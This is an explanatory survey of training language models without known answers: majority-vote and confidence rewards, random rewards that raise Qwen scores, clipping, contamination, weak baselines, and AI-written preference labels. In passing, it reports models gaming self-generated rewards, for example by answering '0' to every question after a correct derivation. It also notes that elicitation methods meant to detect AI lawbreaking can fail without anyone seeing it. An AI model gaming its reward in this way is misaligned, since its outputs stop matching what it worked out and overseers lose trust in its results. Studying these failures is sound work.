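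Bootstrapped prompting failed by marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to a summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). Those labels were coherent and easy to predict from each other, but they reflected a political leaning on questions with no factual answer. Some other methods simply learned to separate mathematics from politics, which may reflect the artificial mixture of the two more than real tasks.

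The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they combined contrast-consistent search with correct labels for the easy number task, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features. In the other, they combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions in the activations, weighting each direction either by how well it agreed with the others or by how well it did on the easy task. On the political statements, only combinations of the directions along which activations varied most followed accuracy over political leaning. These combinations failed on the online comments, and neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges.

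Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. If a company used one of these methods to detect AI lawbreaking that people couldn't recognise themselves, it would have no correct labels to test the method on, and might discover the failure only after serious harm.

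## Majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning

ICM finalizes its labels before training begins. In majority-vote training, the model attempts a problem several times whenever it comes up, the most common answer becomes the problem's new label, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that match it. For a few hundred steps, this can work almost as well as training on known answers, even when many of the votes are wrong, but longer training often ruins the model.

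### From votes to rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model makes 64 attempts at a problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The researchers keep 32 of the attempts for training. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
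4. The training algorithm updates the model, which then makes the next attempts.

The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the baseline in the self-distillation experiments. The score it gives each attempt is called an advantage:

A(j) = (r(j) − mean(r)) / std(r)

r(j) is the reward for attempt *j*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts in the group. If 8 of 32 attempts match the vote, each of the 8 has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model.

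With this method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On the 500 easier problems of MATH-500, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, closely matching the progress of a copy trained on the real answers to the same test questions. On graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

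### A student that beats its own vote

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the original model's majority vote among 64 attempts was right on only 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems. A student that always gave that majority answer would get the same score. After training, single attempts scored much higher than that on average, and the majority vote reached 85.2%.

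The usual theory doesn't predict this. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, consider one problem whose majority answer stays the same throughout training. If *p* is the probability that an attempt gives that answer, training on the vote moves it towards

p′ = p · eᵏ / (p · eᵏ + 1 − p)

where *k* sets how strongly the reward counts. With *k* = 1, a probability of 40% moves towards 64%, then 83%, and eventually 100%. It does so whether the answer is right or wrong, so accuracy should approach that of the original vote and stop there.

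Zuo and colleagues suggest that many rewards are right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 3 give the right one, and the remaining 51 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but the 51 attempts still correctly receive no reward. On AIME 2024, 37% of the initial votes were right, compared with 92% of the rewards.

That 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model's attempts were right only about 13% of the time. Giving every attempt a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, training reinforces only wrong attempts.

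### How wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues argue that the usual theory fails because it considers one problem at a time. A model uses the same weights for every problem, and each GRPO update adds up the changes from a batch of problems. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own attempts caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of one run, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed, but they estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

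They split the update into two parts:

G(vote) = (1 − β) · G(gold) + E

G(vote) and G(gold) are the total changes to the weights that the batch would produce with each kind of reward. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. E is at right angles to the gold update, so it pushes the model in a different direction. Misdirection, *R*, is the length of E divided by the length of G(gold). The study's Proposition 2 gives its size:

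R² = ε · (s(e)² / s(g)²) · [1 + (εB − 1) · ρ(e)] / [1 + (B − 1) · ρ(g)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *B* is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong vote.
- s(g) is the typical length (the root mean square) of one problem's contribution to the gold update.
- s(e) is the typical length of the error from one wrong vote, counting only the part at right angles to the gold update.
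- ρ(e) is the coherence of the errors, meaning how closely the errors from different problems line up on average. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.
- ρ(g) is the coherence of the gold contributions.

Suppose that 30% of the votes are wrong, s(e) equals s(g), the batch has 256 problems and the gold coherence is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated,

R² = 0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.02) = 0.049, so R ≈ 0.22

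If the errors have a coherence of 0.045,

R² = 0.3 × (1 + 75.8 × 0.045) / 6.1 = 0.217, so R ≈ 0.47

Without shrinkage, the update would point about 13 degrees away from the gold direction in the first case and 25 degrees in the second. Adding problems to the batch reduces *R* towards zero in the first case, because unrelated errors cancel while the gold contributions add up. In the second case, *R* only falls to 0.3 × √(0.045/0.02) = 0.45. The difference between random and systematic error therefore applies to changes in the weights as well as to labels.

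### Do the errors line up?

Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that votes and gold answers would produce from the same attempts, for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Even two gold updates point in rather different directions if they come from different problems. The researchers therefore split the problems into two halves and corrected for this:

c = X / √(Y · Z)

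X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y is the cosine between the two gold updates, and Z is the cosine between the two vote updates. *c* estimates how closely the vote and gold updates would agree if the number of problems were unlimited. A value of 1 means they would point the same way, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. For all five models, *c* was between 0.99 and 1.02.

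On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold contributions had a coherence of 0.022 on problems where the vote was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors had a coherence of 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as that of updates from purely random rewards.

The researchers also tested other rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Some were gold rewards with deliberate mistakes. In one set they flipped rewards at random, and in another they flipped the same share but chose the longest correct attempts and the shortest incorrect ones.

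| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Coherence of errors | Agreement with gold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.01 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| Match with the answer of a randomly chosen attempt | 18.9% | 0.006 | 0.96 |
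| Score from a learned reward model | not applicable | 0.054 | 0.98 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most convincing because they have the same error rate and differ only in the pattern of errors. When the flips depended on length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction, even though only about 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Coherence doesn't explain everything. The reward model's errors were the most coherent in the table, but its update stayed close to the gold direction. Shared errors can do little harm if they are small or if they point mostly along the gold update, where they change only the size of the step.

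### Gold answers still win

Training on majority votes and training on gold answers can produce different final models even when their updates point the same way at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, using votes as the reward for one and gold answers for the other. Before training, the majority vote among the model's 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with vote training and 84.5% with gold training.

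Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Vote training therefore mostly made the model more likely to give an answer on the first try that it could already reach by voting. Training on gold labels did this too, but also made the majority vote more accurate.

Vote training corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside its training set. The original model's vote was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, and after 20 training steps the model's vote was right on 13 of them, about 20%. Repeating the original model's vote with different attempts corrected only about 7%. But after training, single attempts on the hardest problems were correct 37.4% of the time, below the original vote's 50.3%. This run therefore shows that learning carried over to other problems, but it doesn't reproduce the full effect that Zuo and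 colleagues found.

Some of that learning may be about format. In the gold run, the share of attempts with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. An attempt without a readable answer gets no reward whether the vote is right or wrong, so even wrong votes can teach the model to give readable answers.

An experiment by He and colleagues also suggests that cancellation isn't the whole explanation. They trained a model on one problem at a time, with a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong attempts. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The batch contained no other problems to cancel the errors, so something useful must have carried over despite them.

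Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain why gold training ended ahead. Doubling the number of problems per step didn't close the gap, which is what their formula would predict when the batch is already large. The errors from different steps pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for random rewards, so they built up somewhat faster than they would by chance. The researchers trained only one model, for at most 26 steps and with two runs per reward. They also measured raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before it changes the weights.

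Vote training has done better in some longer experiments. Wilson and colleagues collected results from six settings in two other studies, where vote training recovered between 55% and 100% of the improvement from gold answers. The lowest figure came from a run that had begun to collapse.

### Collapse in longer training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that training with majority-vote rewards matched the best accuracy of training with gold answers on two sets of mathematics problems. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy with majority-vote rewards peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with gold answers kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

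The easiest way for a model to get the full reward is to give the same answer to every question, because its attempts then always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on science questions, whose attempts all received the full reward because they all gave 0 as the answer. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula.

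He et al. tried to prevent collapse by tuning the settings, but even their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of different training problems mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one run with 32 problems, the model improved on two competition tests even though the researchers had chosen training problems on which almost all the initial votes were wrong. They think a small set makes the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour much.

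Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers another explanation for the effect of size. Some changes to the weights, such as a preference for the answer 0, affect every problem at once. While the model is undecided on many problems, a slight preference of this kind shifts their votes, and the new votes strengthen the preference. The process stops once the model has become confident of a separate answer to each problem. With more problems, each one comes up less often, so the model stays undecided for longer and the shared preference has more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

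N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

Ding tested this on a small network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. The network never collapsed when its design made a shared preference impossible, but it did when Ding added a shared preference back. Adding a bonus for giving both answers equally often kept the network from repeating one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

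More problems help in Wilson and colleagues' account and hurt in Ding's because the two accounts concern different quantities. Wilson and colleagues consider how many problems contribute to one update, where unrelated errors cancel. Ding considers how many different problems the model sees over a long run, during which a shared error can develop even if there was none at the start.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse. Stopping early worked well, and a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to choose when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped, even when they picked those problems by how strongly the votes agreed instead of using gold answers. Finally, collecting all the votes from the original model before training kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.

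Wilson and colleagues found a drawback to such fixed labels. At step 20 of their run, the original model's votes were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% and 35% correct), but produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. The two results are compatible if fixed labels mainly slow training and also prevent the model from earning more reward by changing its own labels.

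### When more votes don't help

A vote can be wrong because the model made too few attempts or because its most common answer really is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability *q* on each of *m* independent attempts, the chance that the vote differs from the model's true majority answer is at most

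exp(−2m · (q − ½)²)

If *q* is 0.4, the vote is wrong at least 87% of the time with 101 attempts and more than 99.99% of the time with 501. Extra attempts therefore make the wrong answer look more reliable. The researchers conclude that nobody can generally detect such mistakes without an outside source of correct answers.

Answers of middling frequency cause a different problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 attempts per problem and found that the most frequent answers were mostly right, the rarest were mostly wrong, and those in between could easily be either.

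GRPO's formula makes this worse. When 8 of 32 attempts match the vote, each has an advantage of 1.73, but when 24 match, each has only 0.58. Attempts that match the least certain votes are therefore reinforced most strongly. This is useful when the answers are known, because rare successes should be reinforced strongly, but in vote training a small majority often means that the label is doubtful. When Yu and colleagues removed this scaling, a small model's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on mathematics problems and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024, where the gain is only about one and a half problems.

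Average accuracy can also hide the loss of problems a model could once solve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes results from three models trained on rewards they generated themselves. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more consistent on problems it already solved fairly often and stops solving those it solved rarely.

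A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, gold labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the model trained only on votes that passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Its average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 from training on gold answers.

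Voting across different wordings of a question is another way to make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards answers to the original question when they match the majority answer to a rephrased version, and vice versa. This kept training stable on two datasets where ordinary majority-vote training collapsed. Adding the rephrased questions to the training set without matching answers across versions did not help as much. The method would still reward a wrong answer if the model misunderstood both wordings in the same way.

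### Rewarding the model's confidence

A model can also reward itself for confidence, without comparing final answers. One common measure is the entropy of its probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the whole attempt. Another measure, self-certainty, rewards the model when its probabilities are far from equal across all possible tokens. Confirmation bias is an obvious risk, since the reward never refers to a correct answer.

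He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on the same model. All five eventually made the model worse, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole attempt led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%, so shorter answers get a higher reward. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a token is easy to predict when the model has just written it several times. Voting and self-certainty lasted longest. The voting reward depends only on final answers, which probably protects it from both problems.

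Short experiments can still make confidence rewards look as good as gold answers. Intuitor, which uses the model's self-certainty as the reward, recovered between 76% and 111% of the gain from training with gold answers in six settings that Wilson and colleagues collected. In one of these, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 4.6% on two mathematics tests before training, 62.1% after training with Intuitor and 65.4% after training with gold answers. The low starting score suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, and much of the gain may therefore be elicitation.

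Wilson and colleagues also compared Intuitor's updates with gold updates, after controlling for the length of the attempts. Agreement between the two kinds of update ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but was only 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models. Both Llama models, unlike the Qwen models, had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from that of the model family.

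## Random and wrong rewards that raised test scores

Majority-vote rewards can work well because many of them are correct even when the vote is wrong. But one popular model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved almost as much with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that its MATH-500 score rose by more than 20 points with random rewards, and also with rewards for wrong answers. The same rewards did little for other model families. Gupta and Joshi still consider the explanation an open question.

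### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps and varied the reward. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer matches the known one | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
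| Wrong answers | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains an answer box with something in it | 13.8 | 63.2% |

All five gains come from the June 2025 version of the study. The abstract of the February 2026 revision repeats only two of them, 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for true answers. An earlier draft, quoted in a 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, gave 16.4 points for format and 28.8 for true answers. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

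The labels used for the wrong-answer reward were the model's own most common wrong answers, so an attempt that earned the reward may still have contained a good deal of sound reasoning. This does not explain the gains from the random reward. Changing the chance of a random reward from 50% to 0.1%, 30% or 70% gave similar gains at different speeds.

Random or wrong rewards helped the Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were based on true answers. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the majority-vote method by Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often had no effect on the others. Much of the evidence for label-free rewards comes from Qwen models, so it may not apply to other models.

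The gains also depended on the date of the test. On the 2024 AIME competition, random and wrong rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, every reward except those based on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

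### How clipping could favour likely behaviour

Random rewards are different from noisy ones. If a checker wrongly rewards a share *a* of incorrect attempts and wrongly rejects a share *b* of correct ones, the useful part of the signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − a − b

With 40% of rewards flipped, J is 0.2, so correct attempts still earn higher rewards on average. With 50% flipped, J is zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when they were flipped on 50%.

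A coin toss also has a J of zero. It is as likely to push an attempt up as down, so the pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision attributes the gain to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far one update can change the model. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the attempt's advantage, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. The effect on random rewards has three steps:

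1. Once r passes 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Random rewards produce both equally often, so the average push is downwards.
2. Once r falls below 0.8, the reverse happens and the average push is upwards. Between the two limits, the pushes cancel.
3. A token that is already likely can't reach the upper limit, so it escapes the downward push.

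*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the third step. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push the token's probability up but never down. If the token starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can cross either. Over many updates, the model should do more of what it already tended to do.

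Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* links this to an earlier training method, whose developers had noticed that the upper limit keeps unlikely tokens from becoming more common.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned in Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with random or wrong rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, so using code more often should raise the score.

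However, the more frequent use of code explains less than half of the gain. If the accuracy of answers with code and of answers without it had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using code in every answer would have raised it only to 60.9%. With random rewards, the score rose to 70.8%, so the model must also have become more accurate on at least one of the two kinds of answer, or its answers must have become easier to grade.

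### Is the clipping effect large enough?

In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training algorithm. Under random rewards, the model's performance stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the average effect of the reward more closely. It changed considerably with GRPO and a related algorithm, PPO, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then ran GRPO on a simple choice between two equally good options, with no language model involved, and it drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start. This supports the claim that clipping favours behaviour that was already likely, though that behaviour can also be wrong.

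In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is too weak to matter. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens in their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Random rewards often still improved the model when they switched clipping off, and performance could decline with clipping on.

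The factor of 17 is less decisive than it looks because it compares typical sizes, and under random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction. Its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a steady part one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17² = 289 steps, roughly the length of the original experiment. The runs without clipping are better evidence, but they conflict with Oertell and colleagues' flat results, and results vary so much between random seeds that neither set of runs is conclusive.

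Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model improves simply by becoming more confident. The entropy of its output fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater confidence can't be the general cause.

They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. For a group of *G* attempts with *n* correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

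n · (G − n) / G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But the loss always equals all the signal that true rewards would have given to the correct attempts, so no useful signal remains on average. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their scores go up.

Two papers also support the link with strength itself. *Mirage or Method?* finds that such surprising results depend on whether the pretrained model can already solve the task in several attempts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, similarly find that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour.

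### Memorised test questions

A model can also score well on a test because it has seen the questions in training, which is called contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for this by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without being shown the rest. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than both models, neither model completed any.

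This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, since a model could have seen the questions and still improved for another reason. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, trained models on 700 of them and tested on another 300. Rewards based on the true answer improved Qwen steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable gains at best on 5-step problems, and those mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of the truth quickly ruined the model's performance.

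The new problems are more recent than those in MATH-500, but they are also long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so choosing a better method helps less than it would in a competition problem. When Wu and colleagues used true answers, they also gave partial credit for near misses. An answer of 200.4 instead of 200 earned about 0.8, which gives the model much more information than a reward of 0 or 1. The result shows that random rewards don't improve everything, but memory may not be the only reason for the difference.

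Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. If a model has memorised an answer, it already gives that answer's tokens a high probability, and clipping would raise it further.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the trained Qwen model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. During training with wrong-answer rewards, perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose for the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers then reset parts of three middle layers (18 to 20) to their weights from before training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, but didn't change on LiveMathBench.

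The classification of leaked questions is a weak point, because Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would also include questions the model had learned to solve or to answer in a readable form. In the layer experiment, the original model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, so it could already answer most of them. Restoring the layers also lowered accuracy on another benchmark, MinervaMath, from 88% to 72%, yet Qwen had completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems in Wu and colleagues' test.

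Yan and colleagues ran a more selective experiment, which gives a rough idea of how much the model depended on these layers. They weakened selected units in layer 19 only when a detector flagged a question as probably leaked. The model lost 19 of its 128 new successes on MATH-500 and none on two newer tests. Memory probably contributed to the gains, but most of the new successes remained.

### Weak baselines and answer format

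A gain can also look large because the reported starting score is too low. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the reported starting scores with official or standardised ones. In most of the papers, the reported starting scores were significantly lower, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation.

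In other published evaluations, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on MATH-500, not 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards would have added about 7 points and true answers about 14. But a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores as well. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't test each model the same way before and after training, so they give reason to doubt the size of the gains but can't provide corrected figures.

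Shao and colleagues' blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Asking the model to use Python added 15.0 points. The researchers say that their training results hold across several prompts, but a model can gain about 20 points without learning any mathematics.

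Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a question, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

The program that grades the answers can also inflate a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning with correct rewards. An untrained model might end with "The correct answer is B", while the trained one puts B inside an answer box. A program that accepts only boxed answers would mark the first response wrong. On one set of science questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that accepted both forms measured 9.8.

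Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from format. When other language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. For a pair with 32 billion weights, almost none of the gain came from format.

Lyu's result doesn't carry over directly to MATH-500. On that test, both versions of the models put nearly all their readable answers in the box, and the format gain was close to zero. Answer placement alone is therefore unlikely to explain Shao and colleagues' results, although they used different prompts and settings. Lyu's correction applies mainly to claims that training on mathematics improved a model in other subjects.

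### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to study what a model is ready to learn. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems, sometimes with true rewards and sometimes with random ones.

An early copy of the model hardly improved with true or random rewards. A copy from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. The next stage, mid-training, used more carefully chosen text. A copy from shortly after it began started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. The test problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain the whole effect.

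Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve later copies of the model from mid-training, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. This inconsistency may partly explain why Shao and colleagues found no such benefit for the finished OLMo models, though they also used different test problems.

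Mao and colleagues then trained two copies of the model, an earlier one from the end of the main stage and a later one from early in mid-training, on the same written attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account concerns how many of the attempts are correct, so it can't explain why two models respond differently to the same attempts.

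In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a set form. One of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics to learn, so the successful run presumably made better use of what the model already knew. That would be elicitation, as with labels chosen for internal coherence. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing its answers.

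Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Choosing the best of 32 runs by its test score does use that information, so their highest scores call for some caution. Their average gains don't have this problem.

### Controls for a new training signal

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include runs with spurious rewards as a control and test several model families. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote rewards raised the score by 27.1 points and coin-toss rewards raised it by 21.4. The majority vote achieved 93% of the gain from true answers, but only about 6 points of its gain clearly come from the information in the votes. This difference is a rough guide, because the same improvement might come from either source.

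The control should differ from the main run only in its reward, and it needs enough random seeds to show the spread. In several of these experiments, a single run with coin-toss rewards could have shown a large gain or a loss. Rewards based on a vote or an answer key penalise unreadable answers, but coin-toss rewards don't, so a separate control that rewards only the format is also useful. The untrained model should get its best available prompt, and the same program should read all the answers, wherever they appear.

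Testing several model families guards against results that depend on one family's habits, such as Qwen's reasoning in code. It doesn't rule out contamination, because different developers may have trained on the same public tests. To rule that out, researchers need questions that are newer than the model or freshly generated. But new competitions have few questions, and generated problems tend to cover a narrow skill. Random rewards gave no reliable gain on Wu and colleagues' long calculations but sometimes gave large gains on Mao and colleagues' word problems. A single uncontaminated test therefore isn't enough to show whether a gain came from the training signal.

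## Preference labels written by AI, compared with human ones

Many requests to an assistant have no single correct answer, unlike the mathematics problems in the experiments with random rewards. For example, there is more than one good way to summarise a post or reply to someone who wants advice. Developers therefore train assistants on preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person or another language model preferred. In the most direct comparison, with people as judges, AI labels worked about as well as human ones. Results are harder to interpret when models are also the judges.

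### From a choice to a reward

Suppose an assistant writes two summaries of the same post and an annotator picks the better one. A reward model, which gives each answer a score r, learns from thousands of these choices by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

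Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, maximised the average of

(1 − β) · r − β · KL

where KL measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β was 0.05. The penalty discourages the assistant from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. It didn't prevent this completely. The trained models often ended their summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to people.

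The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the choices, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model makes them.

### Written principles instead of human labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced RLAIF as a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness only, and wrote roughly ten principles for it to follow. The training had two stages:

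1. The assistant answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

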